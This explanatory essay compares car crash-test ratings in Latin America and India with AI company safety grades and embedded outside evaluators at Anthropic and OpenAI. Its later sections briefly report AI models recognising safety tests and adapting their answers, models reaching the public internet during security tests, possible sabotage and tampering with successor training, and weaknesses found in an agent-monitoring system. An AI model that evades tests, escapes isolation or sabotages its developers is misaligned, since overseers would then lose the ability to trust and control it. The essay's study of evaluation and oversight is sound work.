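Only one of the nine cars, the Geely CK, scored zero. Gover's *Geely bombs crash test* lists one star each for the Volkswagen Gol and the Peugeot 207 without airbags, two for the Peugeot with airbags, and four for the Toyota Corolla. Models from the big international brands Suzuki, Chevrolet, Renault and Nissan scored zero later, in July 2013, according to ANCAP (2013), while the Spanish-built SEAT Leon became the first car to earn five stars from Latin NCAP.

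By the end of its second round, Latin NCAP (2011) had tested seven of the region's ten best-selling cars. It reported that one-star cars dominated the market and were about twenty years behind the standard in Europe and North America. Missing airbags were part of the reason, but the passenger compartments of several models also failed to hold their shape.

### The same car with and without airbags

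The second round included the Nissan March, a new model whose test Nissan had offered to sponsor. Airbags were standard on the March in Brazil, and Latin NCAP declared the result valid only for that market.

A manufacturer can vary the equipment in this way because it can leave out front airbags, their sensors and the matching seat belts without changing the car's body. Where the law requires airbags, or a crash test that is hard to pass without them, every car gets them. Elsewhere the manufacturer can sell them as an option and advertise a lower starting price.

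Latin NCAP gave the Korean-built Kia Rio sedan zero stars in May 2017, although its body stayed stable in the frontal crash. The basic version had no airbags or antilock brakes. According to Latin NCAP's *Zero stars all round for Chevrolet Onix and Kia Rio Sedan* (2017), the Rio did worse at protecting adults in this test than in any other rating programme that had tested it. By then, Kia had promised at least a driver airbag on every new Rio and Picanto in the region.

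Airbags alone were not enough if a car's body was weak. The Chevrolet Aveo, a best-seller in Mexico, scored zero stars without airbags. Latin NCAP tested a version with two front airbags in 2017, and it scored zero again because its structure was unstable, according to IOL's *Chev Aveo gets dismal zero star safety rating*.

Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, found that car showrooms in Mexico, Peru, Chile and Argentina gave buyers little safety information, and some of it was wrong. Some sales staff suggested that two extra airbags would make a structurally unsound car safe enough.

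### The Chevrolet Onix, from three stars to zero to five

Latin NCAP rated the Onix, Brazil's best-selling car in 2017, four times in five years:

| Result | Main equipment | Side impact | Adult stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Two front airbags | Not tested | 3 |
| May 2017 | Two front airbags | Chest reading over the limit | 0 |
| January 2018 | Two front airbags, child-seat anchorages | 10.65 of 16 points | 3 |
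| September 2019 (new model) | Six airbags, ESC, child-seat anchorages | 14.69 of 16 points | 5 |

The Onix lost its three stars because Latin NCAP added a side impact to its tests in 2016. The car had bars in its doors but nothing else in its structure to absorb the energy. The barrier pushed deep into the car, and a rear door opened. Latin NCAP concluded that the Onix would also have failed the UN's side-impact test. The Fiat Palio and the Peugeot 208 stayed within the injury limits in the same side impact, according to Global NCAP's *Chevrolet Onix’s Side Impact Protection Is Worse Than Its Competitors* (2017).

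Eight months later Chevrolet had an improved version in production. Chest protection in the side impact rose only from poor to weak, and the footwell was still unstable in the frontal crash. The test sheet, Latin NCAP's *Chevrolet Onix/Prisma + 2 Airbags* (2018), still lists no side airbags or ESC, so the better side result must have come from the structure or padding.

The 2019 car was a new design with much more equipment. Latin NCAP's *Chevrolet New Onix Plus + 6 Airbags* (2019) gives it 28.34 of 34 points for adult protection, up from 20.24 for the improved old model. Chevrolet had probably begun work on the new car's body before the old model's zero-star rating in May 2017, but could have decided much later to make six airbags and ESC standard.

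Latin NCAP's test sheets do not include the cost of these changes. In 2011 the organization estimated that an airbag typically cost less than $50 to produce, but that figure leaves out sensors, better seat belts and any work on the car's body.

The zero rating does not seem to have ruined the old Onix's sales. Autoworld Dergisi still described it as the best-selling model in Brazil and the region when its replacement arrived. Chevrolet improved the car anyway, much as American manufacturers had responded to the early US ratings when few buyers knew about them. According to Carscoops, Latin NCAP later used the new Onix to put pressure on Hyundai, whose HB20 was a direct competitor.

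### Five Indian cars with no stars

In January 2014 Global NCAP published the first independent crash tests of popular Indian cars. It tested entry-level versions of the Suzuki Maruti Alto 800, Tata Nano, Ford Figo, Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo, which together made up about a fifth of new-car sales. None had airbags as standard, and all five scored zero for adult protection, according to Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India’s Cars Are Unsafe*. Karthik H (2014) reported in *Figo, Alto 800, Nano, i10, Polo receive Zero-star in global NCAP tests* that four of the five also failed the UN's basic test. The rating test's higher speed was therefore not the main reason for the bad results.

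A week before the scores were made public, Volkswagen announced that every Polo in India would have airbags. Global NCAP also tested that version, which earned four stars. According to RushLane, the other four companies had the same opportunity. Autocar's *Indian cars are unsafe, says Global NCAP* describes the withdrawal of the version without airbags as a response to the tests, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. The Polo's body was already stable, so Volkswagen could make this improvement without redesigning the body.

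In a later round, Global NCAP gave zero stars to five more models, including the Maruti Suzuki Eeco and the Mahindra Scorpio. It tested three versions of the Renault Kwid, including one with an airbag, and all three scored zero.

By 2023 some companies were using safety to sell cars. The Wire reported that Nitin Gadkari, India's road transport minister, said manufacturers were advertising six airbags and gaining market share, though he gave no sales figures.

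### A rating in place of a mandate

Gadkari made that remark while explaining why the government had dropped a proposed mandate for six airbags in passenger cars: two at the front, two at the sides and two curtains. The rule was due to take effect in October 2022, but the government postponed it by a year because of supply-chain problems. On 13 September 2023, less than three weeks before the new deadline, Gadkari announced that there would be no such rule, according to Onmanorama (2023).

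He gave ratings as a reason not to require six airbags. The government was about to launch its own programme, Bharat NCAP, in which a car would need six airbags to earn four or five stars. "So, there is no need to mandate six airbags in cars now," he said, according to Autocar Pro. He expected the ratings to push manufacturers to offer them. He also argued that buyers had become more careful about safety and that most companies were already adding the airbags.

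Industry pressure may also have mattered. Some manufacturers had opposed the mandate because of its cost, and Autocar India's *We needn't make six airbags mandatory now, says Union Transport Minister* (2023) reported that the industry was not prepared for it. Bharat NCAP had not yet begun, so Gadkari was relying on a prediction about the effect of its star ratings. American safety groups had similarly feared that NHTSA's rollover label would take the place of regulation.

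Bharat NCAP began in October 2023. It is voluntary, so a company can hold back a car it expects to do badly. It had tested 31 models by July 2026, most of them SUVs, according to Autocar India's *Every car crash tested by Bharat NCAP so far*. A test costs the manufacturer about 6 million rupees, compared with 25 million abroad, according to The Pioneer's *Cars will face tougher safety checks from 2027* (2026). But the low price gives a company little reason to submit a cheap car that would earn one star. Global NCAP's first Indian tests were better at finding dangerous cars because Global NCAP chose the models itself.

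Six airbags have nevertheless spread to some of India's cheapest cars. In June 2026 Autocar India's *Every car that does not have 6 airbags as standard* listed only 17 models on sale. The Alto K10 and the Eeco now have six in every version. The 17 exceptions include the Maruti Suzuki S-Presso, which is the cheapest car in the country, and five Mahindra models. Only the top version of the Renault Kwid has six. That version starts at 547,000 rupees, compared with 430,000 for the basic car, though the difference also pays for other equipment.

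This is a count of models, not of cars sold. A few cheap models can account for a large share of sales, so the proportion of new Indian cars with six airbags could be much lower than the list suggests.

Gadkari's prediction looks at least partly right, but the abandoned mandate may be part of the reason carmakers fitted six airbags. Manufacturers had to prepare for it until a few weeks before the deadline, and those that had already designed side and curtain airbags into a car had less reason to leave them out. This is a weaker explanation for cars such as the Renault Kiger and Triber, which got six standard airbags long after the government dropped the rule.

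India has since returned to legislation for other technologies. In October 2026 the government issued tougher crash-test requirements, to be phased in between October 2027 and 2032, according to Hindustan Times' *India's tougher crash tests for carmakers and the Bharat NCAP star rating* (2026). The government has also proposed requiring automatic emergency braking on new models from October 2030 and on all cars two years later, according to Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory emergency braking for all cars from October 2032*. A stricter version of Bharat NCAP, which will also cover crash avoidance and pedestrians, starts in October 2027. According to Business Standard's *Govt to roll out Bharat NCAP 2.0 vehicle safety programme* (2026), 12 of about 18 manufacturers have volunteered cars for it.

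### Separating the ratings from the laws

Argentina and Brazil made airbags compulsory by 2014, and India required two front airbags by 2023. The spread of front airbags in these countries is therefore poor evidence that ratings spread safety technology. The Onix already had two when Latin NCAP first tested it in December 2014, but that was the year of Brazil's deadline.

Countries without such a law offer a rough comparison, since Latin NCAP publishes its ratings for the whole region. Chevrolet was still selling the Aveo without airbags in Mexico in 2015. The Mitsubishi L200, Chile's best-selling pickup, scored zero without airbags in the same round of tests as the hatchback version of the new Onix, according to Autoworld Dergisi. Chile is one of the richest countries in Latin America, so poverty is not an obvious explanation for the missing airbags. The law seems to have brought front airbags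 into cars after several years of bad publicity had failed to do so.

The case for ratings is stronger where manufacturers went beyond the law. Chevrolet could legally sell the 2017 Onix in Brazil even though it would have failed the UN side-impact test, and Volkswagen did not have to put airbags in the Indian Polo in 2014. Both companies changed these cars within months of a bad result, or just before one. The expectation of stricter laws would not explain this timing, though it may also have influenced them.

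Latin NCAP and Global NCAP do not try to separate the two effects in their announcements. To do so, researchers would need to know each model's standard equipment by country and year, and the date each law took effect. Such a study would be unusually informative because manufacturers sell the same model with different equipment in neighbouring countries, so researchers could compare cars that share a design and a manufacturer.

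The people who run Latin NCAP do not think ratings are enough. In its 2017 announcement, President María Fernanda Rodríguez said that buyers had begun to choose safer cars but only governments could bring faster change. She said that after seven years of tests, she had yet to see any country in the region apply the UN's basic standards.

### Cost, test versions and a harder test

Manufacturers objected that India's airbag mandate would make cars more expensive. Latin NCAP had answered a similar argument in 2011 by pointing out that even the cheapest European cars had airbags and sounder bodies, so the large companies knew how to build affordable cars that passed the UN tests. This reply is convincing for basic protection, but it doesn't show how many poorer buyers would delay buying a new car, or keep riding a motorcycle, if prices rose.

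The choice of test car also affects the score. Latin NCAP tested the most basic version and acknowledged that this partly explained the one-star results, but defended the choice on the grounds that these versions were also the most popular. It bought the cars from dealers, but invited manufacturers to watch the test and discuss the results before publication. It also worked with them to retest some models with airbags, which let a company show how its better-equipped car performed.

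Latin NCAP now gives zero stars to much better cars than the Geely CK of 2010. Its protocol for 2026 to 2029 adds tests of sudden swerving and of automatic braking at night, as well as a dummy that represents a ten-year-old, according to Parabrisas' *Latin NCAP actualizó su protocolo de seguridad* (2026). In December 2026 the Fiat Fastback scored zero under these rules despite having four airbags, ESC and a body that stayed stable in the frontal crash. It lacked head airbags for the back seat and earned no points in the pole test, according to Padeanu's *Stellantis Bombs Crash Test As Fiat Fastback Gets Zero Stars*.

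A buyer who sees only the stars cannot tell the Fiat Fastback from a car with no airbags. *SUV mais vendido da Fiat zera em testes de segurança* (Amaral, 2026) reports that Stellantis, which owns Fiat, has had poor results for its seven most recently tested models, and that the Fastback is still one of Brazil's best-selling SUVs of 2026. Alejandro Furas, the head of Latin NCAP, wants governments to make safety labels compulsory so that buyers see the results before they choose.

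## Public rankings and outside testing of AI developers

Advanced AI models, like Latin American cars in 2010, do not have to pass anything like a crash test before they go on sale. Several organisations now publish grades for the models or the companies that develop them. In autumn 2026, two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let outside testers work inside their offices. The grades have visibly changed what companies disclose, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how companies build or release their models.

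### What the grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A to F. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathers public documents, research papers and test results, and surveys each company on matters that are not public. It sorts this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven researchers and policy specialists then grade each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages their grades and keeps individual grades confidential.

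The table shows part of the scorecard the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI so capable that people might lose control of it.

| Company | Score | Overall | December 2025 | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | C+ | D+ |
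| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | D- | F | F |

Some of the changes since December 2025 are smaller than the letter grades make them look. A C+ starts at 2.3 points, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02. A D covers scores from 1.0 up to 1.3, so Meta's rise to 1.32 may also have been slight. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth partly because the companies it overtook did worse. xAI and DeepSeek fell further, from at least 1.0 to well below it.

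Most of the evidence consists of documents and the companies' own survey answers. The survey for the 2025 edition, for example, asked how long an outside evaluator had continuous access to a model before its release, and whether evaluators could publish without the company's approval (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Evidence about the models' behaviour comes mainly from standard tests.

Another scheme grades the safety frameworks that many developers publish, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only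 52 per cent. The scores measure how complete a company's promises are, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. A company earns one point, for example, by naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI names its program, GPTBot, and describes two ways to block it. A company could earn this point even if website owners thought its data collection was unfair, because the point is for disclosure and readers are left to judge the practice themselves.

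AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the closest of the four schemes to a crash test, and its designers compare it to car safety ratings. It sends a model thousands of prompts that invite harmful replies in 12 categories, such as violent crime and child exploitation, and software counts the unacceptable replies. A model is rated "good" if it produces about as many as a reference system, "very good" if it produces less than half as many, and "excellent" if fewer than one in a thousand of its replies are unacceptable. In the first results, in December 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated "very good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o "good". AILuminate measures behaviour, but only in single replies, so it doesn't show what a model will do when it works for hours with access to a company's computers, as many companies now allow.

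### Whether a grade has changed what a company did

The transparency index provides the clearest evidence of an effect. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the average report contained new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. The companies might have disclosed some of this information anyway, but they did so in response to the researchers' request, so much of the new disclosure can be attributed to the index.

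After that improvement, the average fell to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so not all of the fall is due to companies becoming more secretive. Even so, disclosing something for one edition evidently does not commit a company to disclosing it about its next model.

The Future of Life Institute's safety grades for several AI companies have risen since the first edition in November 2024. According to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Anthropic led that edition with a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies earned a D+ or lower. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached a C and Meta a D+. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody".

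New laws are a strong alternative explanation for these rises. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as well as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Its reviewers then credited Meta with a more detailed framework. As with side airbags, companies may have made these changes more to prepare for laws than to improve their scores.

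The largest developers sometimes retreated from practices the law did not require. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approach dangerous limits, and some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

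This retreat had little effect on Anthropic's grades. The institute's reviewers want Anthropic to reverse the change to its pause commitment, yet its overall grade stayed at C+ and its framework still earned the highest mark of the nine. One reason is that the AI Safety Index, unlike Euro NCAP's overall rating, has no minimum for each category, so good disclosure can compensate for a broken promise.

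Buyers would also find it hard to use the grades the way Swedish fleets used Euro NCAP's stars. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told business readers that the results raised questions about suppliers' governance, but warned that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. If a company required at least a B-, none of the nine developers would qualify, and three would qualify if it required a C. The Swedish rule was practical because many manufacturers already sold five-star cars and each rating applied to the car the fleet was buying.

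Researchers could isolate the effect of a grade by copying the comparison between the two sides of the Toyota RAV4. They would choose practices that cost about the same and that no law requires, some covered by the index and some not, and check whether companies adopted the covered ones faster. Existing comparisons of overall grades cannot isolate this effect because the companies, the evidence and the law all changed between editions.

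### Letting testers in

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why this is inadequate in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026):

- Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and some of the worst failures could happen then. A model might, for instance, tamper with the training of its successor.
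- Much of the risk depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested.

METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran a broader trial for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the "chains of thought" in which a model works through a problem before answering.

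In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's and invited other companies to do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI followed with a similar pledge. Both companies also signed a White House accord in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A competitor's pledge and a government agreement are more obvious causes of these arrangements than a low grade from the Future of Life Institute, although its reviewers had been rewarding outside testing.

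Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets their assignments beside METR's work at Anthropic:

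| Evaluator and company | Team or period | Subject | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Risk assessments, starting with how far AI speeds up AI research | METR's reports, after redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | In stages | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then its monitoring | METR's reports, after redaction |
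| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | One report, after redaction, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers on site | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, but mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers |

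### Who chooses the tests and who can publish

OpenAI and each assessor agree on the subject in advance. METR can then set its own priorities, but only for the training run the agreement covers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, explains its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

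Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version of the report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

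Apollo Research has slightly different restrictions, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

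Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove sensitive information. METR may disclose that Anthropic required this and whether the missing information mattered to METR's conclusions.

These terms give the companies much more control than a carmaker has over a crash test. IIHS does not ask Toyota's permission to publish a measurement, and Toyota cannot choose which IIHS engineers attend. OpenAI's terms also fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, but points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit assessors, and he thinks it chose good ones. OpenAI and Transluce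 plan a broader assessment after the pilot, in early 2027.

### What outside testing has achieved so far

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how outsiders can change a company's published claims. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The model scored so high on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer measure its limits. METR (2026) found the conclusion poorly supported and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

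Outsiders have also found technical faults. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says that external assessments have influenced its decisions on releasing models. Neither result would have appeared directly in a company's grade, but a company can act on a specific vulnerability much more easily than on a grade of D+.

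The largest test of the new arrangement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of further AI, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find problems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

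In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. METR could compare this with a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic wrote there that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was compatible with these numbers but gave readers a more reassuring impression. A reviewer for an index, or anyone else with only the public documents, could not have discovered this.

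In the same assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate reason, since helping competitors go faster could increase the danger. But the weakness of the arrangement is that readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas anyone can recalculate a car's stars from the dummy readings.

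METR also partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR would be unlikely to have published this disagreement if it were merely lending its name to Anthropic.

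### Independence, audits and a mandate

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would normally have to give up the audit.

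METR is more independent financially. It took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, only free use of the company's models. Its critical reviews are also some evidence that the social ties have not silenced it. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access. Crash testers can buy cars from a dealership, but METR has no similar way to get the information it needs without Anthropic.

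In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI assurance levels" to show how much an audit can prove. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and trust much of what the company tells them. Higher levels require deeper access, cover more of the organisation and rely less on the company's good faith. At the highest, auditors continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

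Such a scale would be useful because "independently assessed" can now mean anything from a six-week project on a subject the company approved to months of wide access. However, it measures the strength of the audit, not the safety of the company. A thorough audit could conclude that a developer is dangerous, just as a well-run crash test can give a car one star.

The White House accord is a voluntary commitment like those carmakers made in 2003 and 2016, but it is looser. The 2016 commitment on automatic braking had a measurable target and a date, so anyone could see in 2022 that General Motors had not finished. A promise to work with independent evaluators is much easier to keep. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot plausibly satisfies it, even though it does not satisfy Altman's own pledge.

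In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for a law requiring outside testing of the leading developers. Carmakers praised automatic braking and then sued over the mandate, so it is unusual for a company to ask for one. A mandate would also serve Anthropic's interests, because Anthropic already bears the cost of hosting evaluators and a law would impose that cost on its competitors. That is not a reason to oppose the law. A mandate would remove the main weakness that Gyges identified if the evaluators answered to someone other than the company and the company could not dismiss them.

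### How far the comparison with cars holds

NHTSA and IIHS buy many of their test cars from dealers, so the manufacturer cannot prepare a special one. A tester can buy access to a released AI model almost as easily. But the prompts pass through the developer's servers, so the developer could in principle recognise the tester, which a carmaker cannot do once the car has left the showroom. Models that companies use only internally are not for sale. If Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks arise from internal use, anonymous buying misses them, and testers need the developer's permission or a law requiring access.

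AI tests are also harder to repeat than crash tests. A crash laboratory can fix the speed, the barrier and the dummies, although results still vary between identical cars. OpenAI explains that an AI model's results also depend on the software that supplies its tools and keeps track of its work. Two careful testers who give the same model different tools can therefore reach different conclusions about what it can do. Results also vary with the method of analysis. METR estimated that Anthropic's test scores were growing at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on reasonable choices of method. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and expert evaluators matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. The AI Safety Index is even harder to reproduce because it depends on the private judgement of seven people.

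Crash tests eventually earned trust because researchers such as Kahane could compare scores with deaths on the road. No such records exist for catastrophes caused by AI, and collecting them would require catastrophes to happen. Records of smaller failures are a partial substitute. Apollo Research cites a security incident involving Hugging Face and says that tests of a finished model could not have caught it because the problem arose much earlier in development. A single incident like this can reveal a gap in the testing, much as deaths in top-rated cars led IIHS to add the small overlap crash test, though it cannot validate a rating. A collection of such incidents, sorted by developer and amount of use, might show whether companies with better grades have fewer of them.

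In Euro NCAP's early years, ratings were weakest where the people at risk were pedestrians rather than the car's buyers. Much of the possible harm from AI also falls on outsiders. OpenAI has described cases in which its models reached the public internet during security tests run by other organisations, one of which had meant its tests to be isolated. Car crash tests do not put outsiders at risk like this. The AI Safety Index shows a pattern similar to Euro NCAP's. Converted back into points, the nine companies' letter grades average about 1.6 for sharing information and 0.4 for existential safety. The reviewers may be stricter about existential safety, which is also much harder. But a business customer benefits from good documentation, while it gains no more than anyone else from a plan to prevent a global catastrophe.

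A car cannot detect that it is in a crash test. The nearest thing to an exception is Volkswagen's diesel software, which recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted, until measurements on the road helped to expose it in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software deliberately. AI models can develop the same ability without anyone intending it, and OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. A good result may then show only how a model behaves when it detects a test. Examining ordinary use is a similar remedy to the one for diesels. Apollo plans to do this by searching for sabotage in OpenAI's internal use of its models, which no outsider could do by buying the product.

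Finally, a car stays in production for about five years, while AI developers replace their leading models within months. The July 2026 index used evidence up to 3 June, so it could not count OpenAI's pilot or METR's access to Anthropic. METR published its judgement of Anthropic's July models in November. A model may be obsolete by the time its grade appears, but how the company works is still relevant. This is a good reason to grade companies as well as models, and to keep evaluators on site instead of inviting them once a year.

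Supporters of AI ratings can fairly reply that the first crash tests were also crude, yet they identified very bad cars, which manufacturers then improved. The AI grades likewise distinguish companies that publish a safety framework and allow outside testing from companies that do neither, and a developer can fix these failings quickly. Testing also develops methods and trains staff that a later law would need. Outside evaluators have already caught an argument based on 16 employees' opinions and a public statement that was more reassuring than the private one.

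The case against relying on ratings is stronger for the most serious risks. Among cars, the worst-rated models were usually the ones most likely to kill their occupants. With AI, the companies with the best grades also build many of the most capable models, so the ranking does not show where the greatest danger lies. Anthropic's C+ and Mistral's F reflect how careful each company appears to be, but Anthropic's stronger models may need far more care. Many of the marks are also given for documents, which a company can improve in a few weeks without making any model safer. Governments could also use the grades as a reason to delay legislation, as India did with its six-airbag rule.

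Car ratings are a much better template for testing released AI products for ordinary harms, such as dangerous advice or help with fraud. Testers can buy these products anonymously, run thousands of prompts, repeat the test after every update and, in time, compare the scores with complaints and injuries. An organisation like MLCommons could do most of this without a developer's consent. An evaluator of unreleased models, with secure access and an unrestricted right to report to a regulator, would be closer to a bank examiner than to a crash-test laboratory.
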